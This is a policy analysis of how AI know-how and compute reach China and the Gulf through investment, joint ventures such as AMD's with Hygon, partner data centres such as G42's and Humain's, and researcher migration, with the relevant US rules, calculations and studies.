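US officials worry that American funds might pass expertise to the Chinese AI companies they invest in, whereas their concern about a Gulf fund buying into Anthropic is what the fund might learn. Most American venture capitalists know how to build companies, which is a different skill from training models.

### What an investor brings besides money

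A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and usually tries to help them grow. A partner may join the board, introduce the founders to customers and later investors, find them a finance chief, and advise them against expensive mistakes. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) calls such help "intangible benefits". It lists standing, managerial assistance, networks of investors and talent, market access, and easier access to further financing.

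Nothing on that list is technical knowledge. A partner who has seen the plans of a dozen AI companies can tell a founder which products sell, but probably can't rescue a failing training run. The partner may know an engineer who can, and help recruit that person. A corporate investor such as Intel has its own engineers, so it could teach a company more than an ordinary fund could.

The credibility that American investment brings is easier to observe than any transfer of expertise. Luong's 2024 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* describes how an investment by Intel's venture arm raised the profile of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, and led to money from a state-backed fund in Zhuhai. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* describes American backing as a "stamp of approval" that attracts other investors. The Zhuhai fund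 might have invested anyway, but a small American stake can matter more than its size suggests.

### From 401 deals to a trickle

Luong and Emily Weinstein measured American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021 in a study that CSET published in February 2023. They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and found 2,299 deals, of which 401, or 17 per cent, involved a total of 167 American investors. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of the money raised in all the deals. The American share of that sum is unknown, because several investors usually share a deal and the data did not show how much each paid. Some 91 per cent of the deals with American investors were at venture stages, when advice is most useful to a company.

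Deals with an American investor were also larger. They averaged about $100 million, against

($110 billion − $40.2 billion) ÷ (2,299 − 401) ≈ $37 million

for the rest. This is what one would expect if American names attract other people's money, but also if American investors simply preferred companies that were already raising a lot.

American investment has since shrunk to very little. American investors supplied more than 20 per cent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018 but less than 2 per cent in early 2025, according to figures from the data company Dealroom in China Innovation Watch. For AI alone, *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) finds that deals with any foreign investor fell from a peak of 9 or 10 per cent of total deal value, between 2018 and 2021, to 3.7 per cent. That peak is far below CSET's 37 per cent for American deals alone, so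 the databases must count differently, and the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Much of the decline came before any American ban. Osawa reported in *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* that American money had already stopped flowing to Chinese funds "en masse" by the time the venture firm Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business. Two months later, President Biden signed the order that led to the investment rules. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) lists reasons for the decline besides the restrictions, including American subsidies that made investment at home more attractive and Beijing's funding of local industries.

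### The rules in force and the rules proposed

Since 2 January 2025, Treasury's outbound investment programme has banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and has required them to report others. It covers share purchases, joint ventures, new operations in China and some loans. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is legal, because Treasury does not review each one the way CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. They must file any required report no later than 30 days after the deal is completed. Treasury can force investors who break the ban to sell, and can fine them up to twice the value of the deal.

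For AI, the current rules depend partly on how much compute went into a model. DeepSeek-V3 shows where the lines fall. Its 2.788 million chip-hours were on H800s, which perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. At Heim and Egan's 40 per cent of peak speed, the run took

2,788,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is above the reporting threshold of 10²³ but below the ban at 10²⁵. If DeepSeek had been selling shares in early 2025, an American fund could have bought some because of that model and told Treasury afterwards, provided that DeepSeek wasn't building AI for a prohibited use such as mass surveillance.

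In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law for seven years through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the COINS Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the programme but left most of the technical detail to Treasury. Treasury proposed its new rules on 22 October 2026, is taking comments until 7 December, and must by law issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The existing rules stay in force until then, and the new rules will not be retroactive, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

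Treasury's biggest proposed change for AI would drop the compute thresholds and ban investment in Chinese developers of any "SI system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the technology moving too fast for any single benchmark to keep up.

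| | In force since January 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned AI investments | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if trained mainly on biological sequences), or of AI for certain uses | Developers of any AI system, including agents, robots and self-driving cars |
| AI investments to report | Models above 10²³ operations, and some other uses | Replaced by the ban |
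| Companies based outside China | Covered if Chinese owners hold at least half | Also covered if a Chinese person can direct the management |
| Americans who run foreign companies | May not direct a deal that would be banned | Must also report any notifiable deal they direct |
| Small deals | No general minimum | Exempt up to $50,000 |
| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Still largely exempt |

The exemption for traded shares suggests that Treasury isn't trying to cut off money as such. Someone who buys a Chinese company's shares on an exchange may support the share price but won't sit on the board or find the company an engineer. The rules are better suited to stopping the help that comes with a private investment, but they miss the same help when it comes without one. Treasury says that consulting and technology licensing fall outside the programme unless the parties use them to evade it.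 An American investor could therefore be paid to advise a Chinese AI company that the investor's own fund may not invest in, although export controls might still limit what the investor could teach.

Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, for chips and AI together, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The low number fits other evidence that American investors had mostly left. Some investors may also have failed to report their deals, and Treasury says it has been watching for unreported ones.

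### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta and back

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That spring the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the start-up. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore.

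Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify its review after the company moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that incorporating there let Manus bypass the American restrictions. Incorporation was not enough by itself, because a Singapore company still counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens own half of it. Manus also relied heavily on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, which helped it under the current rules because they measure training compute and it trained little of its own. The proposed rules would close both gaps by covering agent software and considering who directs a company and where it does most of its business.

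In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost at once, and in April 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it began unwinding the deal. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

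On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data users had created since the purchase. By early September its founders were running it again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still unclear who would own it. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder.

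Meta could give back the company and delete files, but it had owned Manus for more than five months before the data systems were separate. Its engineers still know whatever they learned from the Manus team in that time. Neither company has said how much they learned.

Beijing has also tried to prevent a repeat. In late April its economic planning agency told ByteDance and the start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American capital without permission, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Washington fears that American investors will strengthen Chinese AI companies, while Beijing fears that they will take the companies' people and technology abroad. The Manus case gave Beijing more reason to worry than Washington. No public evidence shows that Benchmark taught Manus anything technical, but within a year of its investment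 Manus had moved out of China and an American company had bought it.

### American money in offshore data centres

American money also helps to pay for the foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia backs Nscale, which reportedly supplies ByteDance in Norway, and Nscale's New York listing could bring in other American investors. Oracle, which supplies Tencent, is an American company.

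This money turns into capability more directly than a venture investment does, because the operator spends it on chips. Nscale's $105 million loan financed 2,304 B200s, or about $46,000 each. At that price, $1 million buys roughly 22 chips, equivalent to about 55 H100s. If the loan covered only part of the purchase, $1 million buys fewer. The tenant can use the chips, and the investor doesn't need to teach it anything.

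The outbound rules barely cover these investments. Having a Chinese tenant does not make a British operator a Chinese company, and renting out chips is not the same as developing an AI system. The proposed test of who directs a company could cover an operator that Chinese owners run from behind the scenes, and might also cover one whose contract gives a Chinese tenant power over its management. A tenant that supplies half of an operator's revenue has a lot of influence, but its share of revenue alone would probably not meet the test.

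The remote access rule has affected this money more, although it regulates chips. An operator that might not get a licence is a risky borrower, and banks paused loans to data centres in South-East Asia soon after the rule took effect.

### Can Chinese companies do without American investors?

Critics of the investment rules argue that China has plenty of its own money. *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), a discussion held days after Biden's order, centres on the same issue of how indispensable American venture capital is to Chinese AI companies.

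DeepSeek is good evidence for the critics. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his fortune in hedge funds and refused outside money for years. In May 2026 Lazarus reported that DeepSeek was raising up to $7.35 billion in a round led by a Chinese state fund for the chip industry. She called it the company's first outside investment, though Tng and George list a $700 million DeepSeek deal in August 2025. Neither account suggests that DeepSeek needed American investors. State-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. Chinese AI companies had raised $9.1 billion in 2026 by 12 April, compared with $10.5 billion in all of 2025.

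Those sums are still small by American standards. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 brought in $65 billion, about six times what all Chinese AI companies raised from venture deals in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent can pay for AI out of their profits, but a start-up such as Moonshot has to raise the money. State funds are an imperfect substitute. Luong told the commission that they often suffer from waste, corruption and poor coordination, and that some regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies.

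While the chip controls hold, capital is a less certain way to speed up China's military capabilities than technology transfer, because a Chinese start-up with another billion dollars still cannot freely buy the chips it most wants. The money would help it more with salaries, data and whatever compute it could legally rent. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, overstates this when he argues that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

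The American ban probably does little harm to Chinese companies today, since most American investors left before it began. It could do more harm later by keeping those investors from coming back. Moonshot was seeking $1 billion in May at a valuation of $18 billion, and a company growing that fast would normally interest American funds. But Beijing now requires permission for the same deals, so lifting the ban might not bring the money back.

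Expertise that is already in China will also stay there. After Sequoia split up, its Chinese partners continued their business as HongShan, and they can still advise founders in Beijing.

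## Do joint ventures and partner data centres pass on know-how?

A joint venture partner can often teach a company to build things, whereas an American fund that buys into a Chinese start-up can usually help only in other ways, such as finding it customers. In a joint venture, two firms set up a company that they both own. The foreign firm typically contributes technology, and the local firm contributes money and access to its market.

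If the foreign firm licenses its designs, local engineers get a working example to study and the right to build on it. The firm's engineers may work beside them for months and explain the reasons for design choices, which drawings don't show. The firm may also train local suppliers, who then sell better parts to their other customers. Later, some of the venture's employees leave for competitors and take what they have learned with them.

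A partner data centre needs much less contact. A Gulf company may build the data centre, bring in the power and even pay for the chips, while an American company runs the servers. The building's owner never has to see a chip design or a model's weights. Its staff learn to cool racks that draw 120 kilowatts each and to replace machines that fail. These skills are marketable, but they fall far short of those needed to design a processor or train a model.

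### AMD's Chinese processors

The American chipmaker AMD lost $660 million in 2015 and needed cash. In April 2016 it announced a joint venture with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), which *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) described as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The supercomputer maker Sugon was one of THATIC's owners, according to WikiChip's *THATIC*.

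AMD agreed to supply processor designs and engineering help for $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties on each chip sold (Tom's Hardware, *China Finds Zen*). The designs used x86, the set of basic instructions for which most server software is written, so Chinese chips based on them could run that software without changes.

The partners created two companies, whose roles AnandTech's *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* sets out:

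| Company | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | 51% | 49% | Worked with AMD on the design and with the manufacturer GlobalFoundries on production |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (Hygon) | 30% | 70% | Added its own design elements, packaged the chips and sold them in China |

The usual explanation for this arrangement is AMD's cross-licence with Intel, which limits AMD's freedom to pass x86 rights to outsiders. HMC could hold the sensitive designs because AMD controlled it. But AMD had only a minority stake in Hygon, whose engineers were learning to adapt the designs.

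Hygon's first processors, named Dhyana, were in production by July 2018. They were reportedly very similar to Epyc, AMD's own server chip (Burt, 2018, *Chinese Chip Maker Hygon Builds x86 Chips Modeled on AMD Epyc Design*). The changes included support for Chinese encryption standards. Chips this close to AMD's design did not by themselves show that Hygon could design a successor.

In June 2019 BIS put Sugon, Hygon and HMC on the Entity List, citing Sugon's work on China's most powerful supercomputers and the military uses that Sugon had publicly acknowledged. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that some Pentagon officials had tried to stop the venture. AMD replied that it had briefed several government departments from 2015 onwards, that none had objected, and that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted. AMD said its licence covered a single generation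 of designs.

By then the designs had been in China for about three years. The listing ended AMD's help, but Hygon kept the designs and released several more generations of x86 processors. In 2025 it was reported to be planning a processor with 128 cores, four times as many as the largest Dhyana. It also sells AI accelerators that can run software written for AMD's graphics chips. THATIC, which had renamed itself Hygon Information Technology, went public in Shanghai in 2022. Its revenue rose from about 0.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 9.2 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in 2024.

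This is strong evidence that a joint venture can pass on the ability to produce, at least for chip design. A company that only had AMD's files would have struggled to build on them for several generations. But the venture wasn't the only reason for Hygon's progress. Chinese state buyers wanted domestic processors, which gave Hygon customers and money for research, and China already had other teams designing processors. One of them, Zhaoxin, grew out of a venture with the Taiwanese company VIA and also makes x86 chips. Its chips have generally been slower than AMD's, which suggests that what the foreign partner knows matters more than the legal form of the venture.

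AMD did not pass on the ability to manufacture chips, either. By 2016 it had no chip factories of its own, and GlobalFoundries made the early processors. Hygon still depends on other companies' factories, and the export controls limit which of them can serve it.

### What economists have measured

One success doesn't show how much a typical venture transfers. Economists have better evidence from the car industry, because China long required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with domestic ones to build cars there. The domestic partners also made cars under their own brands. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those cars came to resemble the foreign partner's.

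A simple comparison of firms with and without foreign partners would mislead, since foreign carmakers may have picked the best firms. The economists instead compared different aspects of quality within the same car. In simplified form, they estimated

domestic car's score on an aspect = the car's general level + the average for that aspect + β × the foreign partner's score on it.

Suppose two Chinese firms make equally good cars overall, but one has a partner known for its engines and the other a partner known for comfortable seats. If the first firm's own cars have unusually good engines and the second's have unusually good seats, β is positive. Learning from the partner would produce that pattern, but good management or plentiful capital would not easily do so.

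The pattern appeared, and worker movements and shared suppliers helped explain it. But the effect was modest, with spillovers from the ownership tie accounting for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in affiliated firms' cars between 2001 and 2014, relative to the cars of unaffiliated domestic firms. An earlier version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), found that the requirement had raised the level of quality by 3.8 to 12.7 per cent compared with unrestricted foreign investment.

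The 8.3 per cent covers only the advantage that affiliated firms had over unaffiliated ones, not everything that Chinese carmakers learned from foreigners. If a foreign carmaker trained a supplier that then sold better brakes to the whole industry, both groups improved, and the estimate left out most of that improvement.

In *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2024) used Chinese administrative data to study all international joint ventures in the country from 1998 to 2007, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies. After accounting for this, they found that technology reached both the venture and the Chinese parent company, and that productivity also rose at other Chinese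 firms in the same industry. These spillovers were larger when the foreign partner was American, and they grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

The car study is relevant to AI mainly because it found that knowledge moved with workers and through suppliers. An AI partnership should therefore transfer some know-how if local engineers train models alongside foreign engineers, but little if they only maintain the cooling. The 8.3 per cent figure does not carry over to AI. Carmakers had 14 years to learn skills that stayed useful, whereas a training method may be out of date in two. On the other hand, an engineer can use a new training method without building a factory.

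The work on spillovers suggests that officials should look beyond the named partner, because its competitors may learn too. It also gives a reason for caution about success stories. American companies chose Gulf partners that already had state backing and money, and these partners would probably have grown without the American companies. The spillover data end in 2007 and come from companies that invested in China to produce there, which is very different from hosting someone else's servers.

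### Microsoft and G42

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped found MGX, used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out those purchases (Fortune, 2023). Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). G42 has since removed its Huawei equipment, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

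The board seat gave the American side a view into the Emirati company, whereas officials worry that Gulf funds' shares in AI developers will give the funds a view into those developers. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments. It commits them to American standards on cybersecurity, export controls and responsible AI, according to NTD's *Microsoft Increases UAE Investment to $15.2 Billion*. The weak point is that Microsoft helps to police a company it partly owns. But Microsoft also needs Washington's permission for its own shipments to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so it could lose a good deal by being lax.

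American officials at first trusted Microsoft with chips and not G42. Microsoft obtained licences for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, so this comes to

60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 19,000 H100-equivalents,

more than three times INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. Smith said that Microsoft had met "very strict conditions" to get them. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* notes that these earlier approvals did not extend to Emirati companies.

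Microsoft runs its own cloud in the UAE, so customers there can use its chips and models. Know-how is more likely to pass through the engineering centre that Microsoft has opened in Abu Dhabi, where it plans to attract international engineers and develop AI models for important industries. Engineers who learn to build models there can later work for G42.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, led by G42 with American partners (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster. Under the plan announced that month, G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The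 Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

On 8 December 2026 Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that two buildings were complete for the first 200 megawatts. If racks like those in Jakarta used all of that power, they would supply

200,000 ÷ 120 × 72 × 2.5 = 300,000 H100-equivalents,

a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of OpenAI in 2024. The real figure will be lower because cooling takes some of the power, and a finished building is not yet a working cluster.

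G42 can also buy its own chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB300, each company could buy up to 87,500 H100-equivalents.

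In July 2026 BIS went much further. Its Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same in the UAE, as can Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. Other Emirati companies still need a licence.

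G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected either to become American companies by then or to apply again. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42's executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A new owner could change G42's board and compliance staff, but its engineers would keep what they had already learned.

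The rule does not override controls on particular end uses, so G42 would still need a licence under the remote access rule to buy chips for a data centre with a large Chinese tenant. Inside its data centres, G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which the State Department described as already operational in April 2026. G42 and its American partners were also exploring an additional monitoring mechanism, a "common operating picture" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). G42 says its security gives "verifiable assurance" against diversion (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*), but no public audit has tested that claim.

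One provision of the July rule bears directly on know-how. For a category of less powerful AI chips, it exempts approved entities from this licence requirement for related software and technology as well as for the hardware. Other controls may still apply, and Nvidia has no commercial reason to hand over its designs. But if a chipmaker wanted to set up a design venture with G42, the exemption would remove this obstacle until April.

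### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up Humain in May 2025. The company aims to have 1,900 megawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. The whole country had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in early 2026.

Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's new export status, so Humain depends on licences. In October 2026 Humain announced plans with Nvidia for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts, with the first phase due to start before the end of the year (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain also plans a 500-megawatt project with xAI. The first customer at its campus in Neom is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for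 AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

Humain also has a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, announced in November 2025. This time AMD is supplying finished chips rather than designs. The Saudi partner gets computing power that it can use or rent out, but nothing it could use to develop its own processor.

| Project | Who runs the chips | Status in early December 2026 | Main safeguards |
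|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Operating and expanding | Assurance agreement; Microsoft's own compliance |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Buildings complete for the first 200 MW | American operators; agreement between the governments |
| G42's own chips | G42 | No licence needed until April 2027 | Monitored environment; end-use controls; expiry date |
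| Humain | Humain and its partners; varies by site | First phase of the Nvidia expansion due this quarter | Export licences with security and reporting conditions |

### Is hosting a safe way to share AI?

Supporters argue that if Washington refused to supply the Gulf, Chinese companies would. Their best evidence is G42's removal of Huawei equipment, because an American partnership displaced a Chinese supplier. An American operator can also close a customer's account, and the host needs American goodwill to get the next generation of chips. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argues that the UAE's improved export status will itself strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

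These arguments are strongest for data centres that American companies run. They are weaker for chips that G42 or the Emirati armed forces buy and operate themselves, because the United States cannot switch those chips off.

Critics doubt that Washington judged the risks on their merits. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, says that people and entities linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. It lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The report comes from the president's political opponents, and the timing doesn't prove an exchange of favours, but it is a good reason to want independent checks on G42's safeguards.

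Iranian attacks are a more immediate risk. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people told Reuters that Emirati officials are now considering spreading the later phases over several sites and putting some of them underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. An attack would destroy capability rather than transfer it, and American developers that relied on the campus would lose compute.

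Abu Dhabi learned to train large models without a partner data centre. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then among the strongest openly available models, in September 2023, before Microsoft invested in G42. The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, with researchers it had recruited from around the world. The new campuses could give such a team far more compute, if their operators set some aside for it.

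Saudi Arabia seems to want to do more than host data centres. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to establish a workforce in the country. Start-ups that choose the data centres become Humain's customers, while any that bring engineers to Riyadh to develop their models give Saudi employees a chance to learn the work.

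## How much capability moves when researchers move?

A company can gain another firm's know-how by hiring its engineers instead of forming a joint venture. In early 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and worked on its Gemini models, to lead its basic AI research. Later that year Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. It is hard to say how much capability went with them, because both companies were also buying chips and hiring many other people.

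### What a researcher takes along

Much of what AI researchers know is already in print. In 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published a way to train much deeper networks. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, reports that Nature found their paper to be the most cited of this century. Kaiming He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. American companies were using his method long before he joined either, because they could read the paper, so published methods add nothing to the value of a hire.

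Researchers bring a new employer more capability when they know unpublished results, though the advantage often doesn't last long. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept the training method to itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks, and described how it had trained the model. If an OpenAI engineer who knew the o1 method had moved to DeepSeek when o1 came out, DeepSeek might have saved a few months.

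A broader estimate comes from Epoch AI, which found in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Suppose an engineer leaves with everything a laboratory knows, and the laboratory keeps improving at that rate. After *t* months, the engineer's methods need

2^(*t* ÷ 8)

times as much compute as the laboratory's latest ones. That is 2.8 times after a year and eight times after two. The new employer won't fall behind that fast in practice, since it makes its own improvements and can read about some of the others.

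A researcher also knows what didn't work, which papers seldom report. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If one idea in ten succeeds and every test takes the same amount of compute, someone who already knows the nine failures can find the good idea with 90 per cent less compute. This knowledge is most useful to a company that is short of chips. It becomes less useful over a few generations of models, and it can mislead, because an idea that fails on small models sometimes works on large ones.

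Tacit knowledge lasts longest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every

54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 3 hours.

The engineers had to find the faulty part, restart from a checkpoint and decide whether a sudden jump in the model's error would pass by itself. People get better at this by doing it, and the skill carries over to a new model more easily than to new hardware. Someone who has spent years on Google's own chips would have to relearn part of the job on Nvidia's, and more of it on Huawei's.

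### What the émigré chemists did for American invention

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger measured what happens when many skilled researchers move at once. They studied the chemists who went to the United States after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars in April 1933.

They sorted chemical patents by research field and compared how patenting by US inventors changed after 1933 in fields where the émigrés had worked and in fields where only other German chemists had worked. This comparison controls for any general growth in the areas where German chemistry was strong. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields.

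The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To account for this, the economists predicted which fields émigrés would later be active in from the fields where the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, because the dismissals had nothing to do with those fields' prospects in America. This test also showed a substantial increase.

The émigrés had their effect mainly by drawing new people into their fields. American inventors already in those fields did not become much more productive. If the same is true of AI, a returning professor who trains fifty students may matter more in the long run than an engineer who brings a company one good method.

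The 31 per cent figure does not apply directly to AI. Some of the inventors who entered the émigrés' fields may have left other fields, so American invention as a whole may have grown by less. Many of the émigrés were also established scientists, and they arrived in a country with a large chemical industry ready to use their work. China has an AI industry that could use the work of arriving researchers, but its companies can't freely buy the chips they need.

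### How many researchers have gone back to China?

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It follows up on a sample of researchers from the Global AI Talent Tracker, published in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo had randomly chosen 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and looked up the careers of their 675 authors. Exactly 100 of these researchers had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at an American institution.

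Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Sheehan called this retention "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The retention rate fits the older pattern for students. According to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

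With only 100 people in the sample, the true share returning could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. The study also classified institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Everyone in the sample had reached the United States by 2019, before many of the later visa restrictions.

The ten who left were unusually influential, so their number alone does not show how much capability moved with them. Two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Much of his American research was public by then, so he mostly brought Moonshot his own ability and experience.

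The China centre at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took over the tracker after MacroPolo closed in 2025. Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports the tracker's results for NeurIPS 2025, which show a large shift toward China since the earlier editions.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
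| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The two Carnegie publications give slightly different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put the United States at 42 per cent and China at 28 per cent, but the trend is the same. The method also changed. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how, for 2025, the researchers used career histories that authors had entered on OpenReview, the conference's submission site, and processed more than 10,000 of them with AI tools and human checks. The earlier samples were much smaller, and authors who fill in a complete history may differ from those who don't.

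A larger problem with the tracker is that people who publish at NeurIPS are not always the ones who know how to build frontier models. Peking University has replaced Google as the institution with the most authors in the tracker. American laboratories now keep much of their best work secret, so it probably undercounts the people whose departure would hurt those laboratories most.

The increase from 57 to 69 per cent could come from researchers going home or equally from graduates who never left. Carnegie's explanation, that jobs in China have become easier to find and American visas harder to get, points to the second. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three quarters of the Chinese authors accepted at the conference over the previous decade worked abroad. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports that China has added more than 2,000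 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018.

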